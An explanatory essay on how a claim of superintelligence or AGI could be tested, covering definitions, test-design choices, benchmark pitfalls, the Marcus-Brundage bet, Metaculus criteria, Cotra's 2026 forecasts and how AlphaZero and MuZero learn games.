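# What Would Count as Superintelligence: Tests in Games, Software and White-Collar Work

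## What "superintelligence" means and what a test of it must specify

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and researchers still cite his definition widely. Anything with this level of ability would qualify, though digital computers are the most discussed candidate.

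Informed people disagree about whether a machine could ever become superintelligent, partly because of the wording of the definition. "Greatly", "human" and "virtually all" can each be interpreted in several ways. Two people can agree on all of a machine's scores and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because one compares it with an average adult and the other with the best living specialist. A usable test has to define these terms before anyone looks at the results.

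### The word and its neighbours

The idea predates Bostrom's book. In 1965 the British statistician Irving John Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He also guessed that if engineers could build a machine with the intellect of an ordinary person, they could build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.

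Three decades later, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. His 2014 definition is less specific about whom the machine must outperform, since "human performance" could mean almost anyone's. He and Good require similar breadth. The engineers' association IEEE, in *hyper intelligence*, interprets "virtually all" as excluding systems that outperform people only on a limited set of tasks.

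Chess programs are the standard example of systems that are superhuman in only one domain. Computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, but the programs that do so cannot write a letter or plan a dinner.

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a human across most mental tasks, though definitions differ on which human and which tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. A system could qualify as an AGI without beating the best humans at anything. A superintelligence must have the breadth of an AGI and also outperform people by a margin like the one chess programs have in chess.

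In September 2026 American politicians began to use the word in other ways. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes President Trump's attempt to rebrand artificial intelligence with a phrase that specialists already used for something else. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence". Under the order, reprinted by the Hindustan Times in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026), the new term covers everything the old one covers in federal law. That includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so an email spam filter would plausibly count. The order also gives Trump's science adviser sixty days to propose a new statutory definition, but only Congress can enact one, as the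 law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

Opponents of the technology define superintelligence differently again. The bill Sanders and Casar introduced that same month would ban any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Most people would call a system that matches humans AGI. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, reported that the bill covers systems that surpass humans across most fields, which is a higher threshold. From here on, "superintelligence" has Bostrom's meaning.

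### Five choices that make a test

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" hides decisions about which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort to use. To get a verdict from a test, the tester must also decide how often the machine has to succeed and how much time and money it may use.

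An invented example shows how much these decisions matter. Suppose a hundred companies, each with about forty employees, need an annual tax return. Each company has a ledger, a year of bank statements and last year's return. An independent examiner accepts a return if she finds no error that changes the tax owed by more than 1 percent.

| Who prepares the return | Accepted, out of 100 | Time per return | Cost per return |
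|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult with the official instructions | 10 | 40 hours | $1,000 |
| Practising accountant | 90 | 12 hours | $1,800 |
| Best individual tax specialist | 97 | 10 hours | $6,000 |
| Accounting firm with a preparer and a reviewer | 99 | 20 hours | $5,000 |
| Machine | 93 | 30 minutes | $60 |

Take the choice of humans. Against the median adult the machine is far ahead, with more than nine times as many accepted returns. It edges past the practising accountant. It loses to the best specialist, who is the person Good's definition points to, and it loses to the firm, though neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's sets the bar at an organised group. Yet companies hire firms for a reason: a second reader catches the first one's slips, and an organised group can be more reliable than any of its members. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at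 least an upper secondary education, and they would report what percentage of that sample a system outperforms. This is a sensible yardstick for general ability. It is a poor one for superintelligence, because a sample of ordinary adults may contain no tax specialist at all, and Burnell and colleagues themselves concede that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human capability. (Google DeepMind has also put forward a much higher bar, set by whole research fields.)

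A test must also specify its tasks. "Preparing a tax return" can mean filling in the forms from tidy records, which is what the hundred companies supplied. It can also mean the accountant's whole job, including calling the client about missing invoices, working out whether the director's van is a business expense, and answering the tax authority's letter eight months later. Suppose the machine succeeds in only 40 cases out of 100 when the job includes all of that, while the accountant still manages 85. The same machine can then beat the accountant or lose badly, depending on how the test defines the task. Someone must also choose which jobs and skills stand for "virtually all domains". At the extreme, Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence over every computable environment, giving simpler ones more weight.

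Preparation and tools can change the result just as easily. The machine may have had tax software that does the arithmetic, and its developers may have tuned it on ten thousand returns of the same kind. Without the software, it might fall to 70. If it kept the software but the test moved to a country that rewrote its tax code last month, it might get 60 returns accepted, while an accountant who spent two days with the new code might get 85. Six months of evening classes would also lift the median adult well above 10, so a tester who forbids the classes but allows the machine its ten thousand returns needs to justify that choice.

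A test must specify how reliable success has to be. If the threshold is getting more than half the returns right, everyone in the table passes except the median adult, but if it is 95 percent, only the specialist and the firm pass. The gap widens when a job repeats. A company that wants ten correct returns in ten years has a 48 percent chance of getting them from the machine (0.93 multiplied by itself ten times, assuming that the errors are independent) and a 90 percent chance from the firm. A success rate also doesn't show how serious the failures are. The accountant's ten rejected returns might contain small misjudgements, while one of the machine's seven might claim relief for a subsidiary that does not exist. Burnell and colleagues add that the same AI system, given the same task several times, can produce wildly different results.

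In this example, the machine is cheaper and faster. For the price of one accountant's return, the company could run the machine thirty times and compare the answers, or run it once and pay a human to check the result. If the test were who does best for $400, the machine with a human reviewer would probably win. If the machine instead needed $20,000 of computing and three weeks per return, its 93 would be scientifically interesting but have no commercial use. Burnell and colleagues treat response speed as something to measure alongside ability, because a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

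Whatever the tester chooses, a superintelligence could hardly be "greatly" more correct than the firm, which already gets 99 out of 100 returns accepted. It could still do the work faster and more cheaply. Tasks with a right answer that good humans usually find can show that a machine is inferior. Showing that it is vastly superior requires tasks on which even the best humans leave more room for improvement, such as open-ended research or a game that nobody plays perfectly.

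### The vocabulary of measurement

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The hundred returns, with the examiner's 1 percent rule, are a small benchmark. If the machine and the accountant had each worked on a different random set of a hundred companies, chance alone would typically move the difference between their scores by about four points, so the machine's three-point lead is no evidence that it is better.

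The *human baseline* is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks, under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues want the people to have the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the machine. Many comparisons fall short of that. A score of "human level" means little if the people were hurried or were unpaid volunteers, or if the figure was estimated without testing anyone.

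A *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In the tax example, it would open the ledger, pass pages to the model and type the model's figures into the form. A better harness can raise a score without any change to the model. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and the whole system is what people will use. They admit that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Their preference seems right for finding out what a product can do. Results with a plain, common harness are more informative about how much of the achievement belongs to the model and how much to the engineers who built the harness.

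*Training-data contamination* occurs when the material used to train a system included the test questions or close copies of them. A high score may then reflect memory. Good described this problem in chess before programs were strong enough to have it. He wrote that a machine could sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, and that this would be "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling White's back-row pieces at random before the game, keeping the two bishops on squares of opposite colours, and setting out Black's as a mirror image. By his count, this gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions. It makes memorised openings useless but leaves the general principles of chess unchanged. Testers now address contamination by writing new questions and keeping them private. Burnell and colleagues recommend such held-out tests and note that many of the good existing benchmarks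 are fully public. They also call for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, because outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes.

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when top scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. If three of a hundred questions have faulty answer keys, a system that answers every question correctly may score only 97, and the difference between 96 and 97 is noise. Saturation shows that machines have mastered that set of questions, but not necessarily the ability the questions were meant to measure.

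A system has *jagged capability* if it is far above humans on some tasks and below them on similar ones. People's abilities are uneven too, but someone who can prepare a complicated tax return can almost always remember what a client told her a week ago. It isn't safe to assume the same of a machine, so a tester who samples only a few skills can badly misjudge the rest.

### Two ways to define AGI

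The main finding of *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is that the abilities of current machines are jagged. The paper, by thirty-three authors led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Psychologists built up this theory over a century through factor analysis. They gave many people many different tests, looked at which scores rose and fell together, and inferred a set of underlying abilities.

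Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory, weight each at 10 percent, and divide each into narrower parts. General knowledge, for instance, consists of commonsense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2 percent each. A commonsense question can be as simple as what happens to a glass bottle when it falls on concrete. A system that passes everything scores 100 percent and counts as an AGI. In October 2025 the group published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

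| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

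These figures do not describe any system of late 2026, but the pattern in them is still instructive. The total more than doubled in about two years, with the largest gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, while the scores for three abilities did not change. One of those abilities was storing new long-term memories, such as a user's corrections or the gist of a story, where both models scored zero. So GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and a zero in something that every healthy adult does without effort. A reader who sees only its total of 57 percent could mistake it for a mediocre all-rounder.

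The approach's clear advantage is that it fixes the humans and the tasks in advance. Because AGI requires the full 100 percent, a machine also cannot make up for a missing ability by excelling at another. The weakness is that factor analysis found these ten abilities in people, and a machine's skills may not cluster in the same way. A short memory test is a fair guide to how well a person remembers in general, but a machine might pass it using a method that fails everywhere else. Burnell and colleagues, who propose their own ten faculties, accept that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to artificial systems and that such systems may have processes humans lack. They also criticize earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues' framework specifies tasks that assessors mark by hand, with no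 fixed dataset, so two careful assessors could arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this openness as a strength, since testers can use the best evaluations available at the time.

Their framework leaves out specialised, economically valuable know-how, and they state that its score does not directly predict automation. A machine could score 100 percent and still, like most well-educated adults, be unable to prepare the tax return.

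OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Preparing a tax return counts under this definition, as does any other work that people pay for. The definition doesn't require a theory of the mind, because it doesn't matter whether a machine's memory resembles ours if the machine does the work better than people.

The charter provides no way to test whether a system meets its definition. It does not specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones. Physical work such as nursing and plumbing is economically valuable, so a machine that surpassed everyone at desk work might still fail because it could not do physical work. Unpaid work, including most child-rearing, is not counted. The list of valuable work also changes, because once machines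 do a job for next to nothing, its price falls and people move on to selling something else. Evidence from the labour market can lag behind what machines can do, since an employer may keep an accountant for years after a machine could replace her, for reasons of law, trust or habit. It can also overstate what machines can do, if an employer replaces her with a worse one because it is cheap.

The two definitions can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same machine. Aguilera Briones tested a simplified claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Under the psychometric definitions, the evidence did not support the claim. Under the economic ones, the claim could not be judged because data on whether machines were replacing labour were lacking.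 One person did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a finding. Aguilera Briones also argues that a company's stake in a particular verdict doesn't make its definition false, but does compromise the definition's independence. This applies with some force to OpenAI's charter, and it gives outsiders grounds to want a test written and marked by someone other than the company.

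## A bet on ten tasks: Marcus against Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years there, expected fast progress.

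If the machines manage at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they manage fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even (20,000 divided by 22,000), while Marcus needs only 9 percent. As both men point out, the odds reflect Brundage's confidence but reveal little about Marcus's. Both also promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 people had predicted the outcome by January 2025, and *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed Brundage with a 17 percent chance of winning, far below what he needed to break even.

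A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, which the two men put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. A machine can get credit for a task nobody has made it do, for instance because there is no money in it. This favors Brundage, but it also means the judges may have to decide without seeing a demonstration.

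Ten unrelated programs, one for each task, would not win the bet. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some extent, since no human writes a great screenplay without having seen a film, but they may not build it from scratch for that task alone. The judges again decide how much tailoring is allowed.

### Where the tasks came from

The list grew out of a challenge to Elon Musk. In May 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, questioned Musk's record on dates and offered him a bet. The stake was $100,000, and Marcus had worked out the conditions with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, set out five tasks, of which an AGI would have to manage three:

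- watch a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- cook competently in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check

According to The Next Web (2022), Marcus had arranged the tasks from the easiest for most humans to those that require a lot of expertise. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had not replied when Wadhwa and Marcus published their article.

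Four of these five tasks reappear almost word for word in the 2024 bet. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking and all other physical tasks because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. This is reasonable in a bet about intellect, but it removed the sort of task on which machines compare worst with people, such as making dinner in a stranger's kitchen, which many adults can do.

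The other six tasks come from a later essay by Marcus that set a higher standard. He and Brundage describe the earlier source as criteria for AGI and the later one as criteria for "intelligence on par with leading humans". By then Marcus had also challenged Musk a second time, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, over a prediction that AI would soon be smarter than any single human.

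The January 2025 Metaculus page gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning the bet, but it gave a 96 percent chance that AI would complete more than two of Marcus's earlier tasks before 2030. The later deadline explains part of that gap, and the harder tasks in the bet probably explain much of the rest.

### Which humans the tasks imply

Marcus and Brundage say four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two require experts, and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". The order of the list makes it fairly clear which tasks belong to which group, though they don't label each one.

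| Task | Human implied |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult |
| 2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive | Ordinary adult |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, with no obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
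| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Expert |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most proficient |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Most proficient |
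| 10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Most proficient |

Some of these labels are doubtful. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem, a contributor to an online physics forum, asked how much education the ordinary adult is supposed to have, and suspected that most people would find the first four tasks harder than Marcus expects. The obituary task supports this. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that the obituaries must meet the *New York Times* standard, which turned a task a literate adult could attempt into one a newspaper pays specialists to do.

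The proofs changed in the other direction. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Davis and he agreed on a softer version. The test would use twenty papers from different areas of mathematics, and each proof could rely only on theorems and definitions that already exist in formal libraries, or that a limited amount of further reading can connect to them. The machine has to get all twenty right. That is still severe: a system that succeeds on 95 percent of such papers would have only a 36 percent chance of a clean sweep. But at least everyone knows what counts as passing. None of the other nine tasks comes with a number of attempts. One good legal brief might satisfy one judge, while another might want fifty without a single invented case. (Whether anyone can establish that 10,000 lines of code contain no bugs is a problem of its own.)

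Tasks seven to nine also require "little or no human involvement", which is hard to reconcile with an allowance of ten person-weeks. The machine would presumably still be the book's author if an engineer spent those weeks setting up the system, but arguably not if an editor spent them choosing the best of forty drafts. The published terms don't distinguish between these uses of the time.

### AGI or superintelligence?

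A reader commented under the bet that tasks seven, eight and nine were "verging on 'super' intelligence" and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, published by the research firm Forrester in September 2026, makes a similar complaint, accusing independent critics such as Marcus of moving the goalposts for AGI towards superintelligence.

The complaint matters because Brundage can't win on the easier tasks alone. A system that passed everything except the books, screenplays and discoveries would score seven, so he needs at least one work of prize-winning calibre.

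That is too demanding as a definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the abilities of a well-educated adult, and hardly any well-educated adults will write a Pulitzer-calibre book. Forrester notes that Marcus helped develop that definition, so Marcus has endorsed two very different standards.

Winning the bet would not require superintelligence. People win Pulitzers and Oscars every year, and a superintelligence would have to do much better than people can. A machine that passed all ten tasks would match the best people in several fields and be more versatile than any of them, but it might not be better than the best of them at anything. This objection is weakest for task nine, because a machine that could produce a Nobel-calibre discovery whenever someone supplied a million dollars and ten person-weeks would outdo any living scientist.

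Marcus has a fair answer to the charge of moving the goalposts. He and Brundage fixed the tasks in 2024, and Brundage, who had good reason to reject an unfair list, accepted this one at odds of ten to one against himself. They also claimed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that a system with fewer can't be an AGI. Marcus is less convincing when he uses the list to rebut somebody else's claim of AGI, because a machine could fail the bet badly and still be as capable as a typical adult. He used it this way in September 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that Marcus referred directly to the ten tasks in his reply.

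### The score in late 2026

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it would be great to see whether the model could make progress on the ten tasks. He added, "No AI to date has succeeded on any, AFAIK [as far as I know]." Shortly before the release, he had written in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that even five out of ten would surprise him. Brundage does not appear to have published a score of his own.

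The score of zero out of ten is Marcus's own opinion as one of the bettors, from a post he called very tentative, and he gave no reasons for individual tasks. He was also judging what AI has already done, while the judges must decide what it could do with a million dollars and ten person-weeks. Nobody seems to have spent that much on getting a model to write obituaries. Still, if Marcus is even roughly right, the complaint about superintelligence can't explain the score, because four of the tasks are supposed to be doable by ordinary adults.

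The proof task shows how much the exact wording matters. Davis, whom Marcus quotes in the earlier post, thinks that turning human mathematics into strictly logical form is not close to being solved. He points out that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has spent two years leading a project to formalise Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Davis argues that Buzzard would be using AI if it could cut that work from years to weeks. This is good evidence that machines can't yet formalise *arbitrary* proofs, as the original task required, but much weaker evidence about the softened task, because Wiles's proof depends on a great deal of mathematics that the formal libraries lacked when Buzzard started.

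A newer result may count towards task nine. In late November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported, in *AI #196*, that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He wrote that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the Lean version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If that account is correct, few people would dispute the result's calibre. The judges would still have to decide whether a theorem is a scientific discovery (there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics) and whether work with a human collaborator can meet the condition of "little or no human involvement". In the same post Mowshowitz described AIs as remarkably bad at writing, which makes success on the book and screenplay tasks look less likely.

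### Metaculus's four criteria

Metaculus has long run a question on when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. It requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a typed Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" is
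- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

A bright teenager could meet all four criteria, which demand far less than the skill of a Pulitzer winner. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, claimed that machines had met the first three, leaving only the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

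Mollick's tally includes three different models, but the question requires a single model to pass all four tests. A recent model could probably do whatever its predecessors did, but somebody has to run it through all four to be sure. The Turing test is also open to dispute. No program won the Loebner Silver Prize before the contest ended, so people can argue about how long the conversation must last and how expert the judges must be.

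*Montezuma's Revenge* became notorious among researchers because the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score has almost nothing to learn from. A current language model has an advantage because it has probably read walkthroughs of the game. The wording limits hours of play but not reading, so it is debatable whether such a model would be learning the game or remembering it. There is also no commercial reason to have a chatbot attempt a forty-year-old game. Marcus and Brundage avoided that problem by letting their judges give credit for a task that nobody had attempted.

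### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, tried a third approach. In mid-January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she named two tasks in each of five categories. She estimated about an 80 percent chance that machines could do the easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20 percent chance for the harder one. Where the budget mattered, she assumed the machine could spend about as much as a human would charge for the job. She warned that some forecasts would be hard to test directly, in which case she would rely on the judgement of friends who know the technology well.

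She scored the list on 13 August, more than four months before the deadline. She delegated much of the research to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and then made up her own mind. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives these verdicts:

| Category | Easier task (80%) | Verdict | Harder task (20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not met |
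| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film with at least two characters | Close, not met | Make a film of over 10 minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably met | Make a text game or visual novel to rival named favourites of hers | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous, met "in spirit" |

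In the fifth category, playing games, she judged the easier task (*Pokémon*) met and the harder one (*Slay the Spire 2*) not.

The olympiad gave the clearest result. Other people wrote the problems and set the marking scheme, and several AI systems scored 42 out of 42, so nobody had to decide which problem was the hardest.

The birthday party is at the opposite extreme. The machine has to find a date, send invitations, track replies, and order food and a cake within a budget while respecting the guests' diets. Cotra felt that AIs could already do each part, but she knew of no case in which one had done the whole job. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol thought it hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view, but added that agents might manage it if someone put more effort into the set-up and more money into computing than a child's party is worth. Her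 forecast was about what AIs *can* do, so the task might still count even if nobody thinks it worth the expense.

She had no such doubts about the wedding, which involves choosing a venue, negotiating with caterers and photographers, and keeping a seating chart. She reasoned that people would pay for an AI that could do this, so she would have heard if one had planned an entire wedding. Not having heard of one is stronger evidence for weddings than for birthday parties, because there is more money in weddings. She expects poor reliability and judgement to be the main obstacles. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how experimenters have begun to look for such weaknesses by having AI agents organise live events and manage a real café and a shop.

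The video forecast showed a risk in the method. Fable at first reported that machines had already made a suitable four-minute film, but when Cotra told the models to find the best examples, they found simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. She also admitted that she had set the two video tasks too close together, since most of the difficulty of a ten-minute film may be in making four coherent minutes. She had named herself as the judge of the longer film, which had to be hard for her, "not a film buff", to tell from a festival film.

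For the visual novel, both models cited games on sale that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that most of them had taken more human effort than the single paragraph of instructions she had allowed, but she thought a good general-purpose harness could probably meet her terms.

Writing a mathematics paper turned out to involve two tasks, getting the results and explaining them. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal checkers had verified. But Cotra had written that the AI must "write a paper", and several people told her that agents could not explain their results well enough to do that. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she called the forecast beaten in spirit, but conceded that it might hold through the year on a strict reading.

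Cotra concluded that machines were reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but this depends on how the doubtful cases are counted. Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten forecasts would come true by 31 December, four of the easier ones and one of the harder. By mid-August some 60 percent of the time had passed, so three would have come true at an even pace. Counted generously, four had: *Pokémon*, the visual novel, the olympiad and the paper. Without the visual novel and the paper, only two had, and progress looks slower than she expected.

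She also pointed out that she had chosen her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI, a bias that would affect any list of this kind. In January she had given a 5 percent chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could pursue ambitious long-term goals in any field better than that field's leading expert, at comparable speed and cost. That ability is much harder to put on a list, and a machine could pass all ten of Marcus and Brundage's tasks without having it.

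## AlphaZero and MuZero: superhuman play after training on each game

Task four in Marcus and Brundage's bet is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. The best-known game-playing programs instead became superhuman by practising one known game far more than any person could. The standard example is AlphaZero, from the London laboratory DeepMind. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board.

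Earlier chess programs, including the one that beat the world champion in 1997, evaluated positions with formulas that programmers and grandmasters had tuned by hand. AlphaZero was given the rules and began by playing random moves.

### How AlphaZero learns a game

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search algorithm. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every move and an expected result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). At the start of training, the network's settings are random, so both outputs are useless.

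Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It follows a possible sequence of moves from the current position, using the rules to work out the board after each one, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the evaluation into the value of every move that led there. It does this 800 times per move during training.

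The search has to divide its attention between moves that look good and moves it has barely tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. Leaving out a term that hardly matters in short searches, the program picks the move with the highest total of:

value so far + 1.25 × network probability × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

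Suppose the search has made 100 visits. A queen move has had 79 of them, with a value of 0.60 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and a network probability of 0.5, so its total of value plus bonus is 0.68. A knight move has had only 9, with a value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.2, and its total is 0.75. The next visit goes to the knight move even though its value is lower. Each visit to the knight move shrinks its bonus, so if its value stays lower, the search returns to the queen move.

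The final share of visits each move receives is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because it reflects what happens several moves later. The program chooses its move in proportion to these shares, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends.

Each position from the finished game becomes a training example. The program adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

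(result − expected result)² − sum of (search share × log of network probability) + a small penalty on large weights

If the network predicted a result of +0.4 and the player lost, the first term is 1.4 squared, or 1.96, and training lowers the prediction for similar positions. If the search gave 70 percent of its visits to a move that the network had rated at 10 percent, the second term raises that rating towards 70 percent. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces better training targets. The process needs no human games.

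Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported the full results in *AlphaZero*. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. It won 91.2 percent of its games against the champion shogi program Elmo and 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous Go program. AlphaZero played only programs in these matches, not people, but programs had already beaten human champions at all three games.

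### MuZero: a learned model in place of the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the game's rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules in all three roles with a learned model.

One part of the model converts the current board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs the next hidden state and any points scored. A third outputs move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero can therefore search several moves ahead without computing the actual board positions. To train the model, the program feeds it five consecutive moves from recorded play and adjusts it to reduce errors in the predicted points, results and move probabilities. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board,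 so it can leave out details that don't affect play.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also learned 57 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, which AlphaZero was not designed to play. Atari researchers usually report a *human-normalised score*, on which random play gets 0 percent and a professional games tester gets 100 percent:

(program's score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score)

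MuZero's median score across the 57 games was 2,041 percent, but it scored below the tester in six of them. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in Metaculus's criteria, and did worse than random play in *Skiing* and *Solaris*.

### How much practice this took

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, estimated how long a professional would take to play as many games as AlphaZero, assuming about five games a day. At that rate, AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go would take 21,000,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 365, or about 11,500 years. The same method works for the other games. Atari is simpler because the console shows 60 frames per second, so the number of frames can be converted directly into playing time.

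| Training run | Amount of play | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 24,000 years at five games a day |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 13,000 years at five games a day |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 11,500 years at five games a day |
| MuZero, each Atari game | 20 billion frames | 10.6 years without a break |
| Common Atari allowance, each game | 200 million frames | 39 days without a break |
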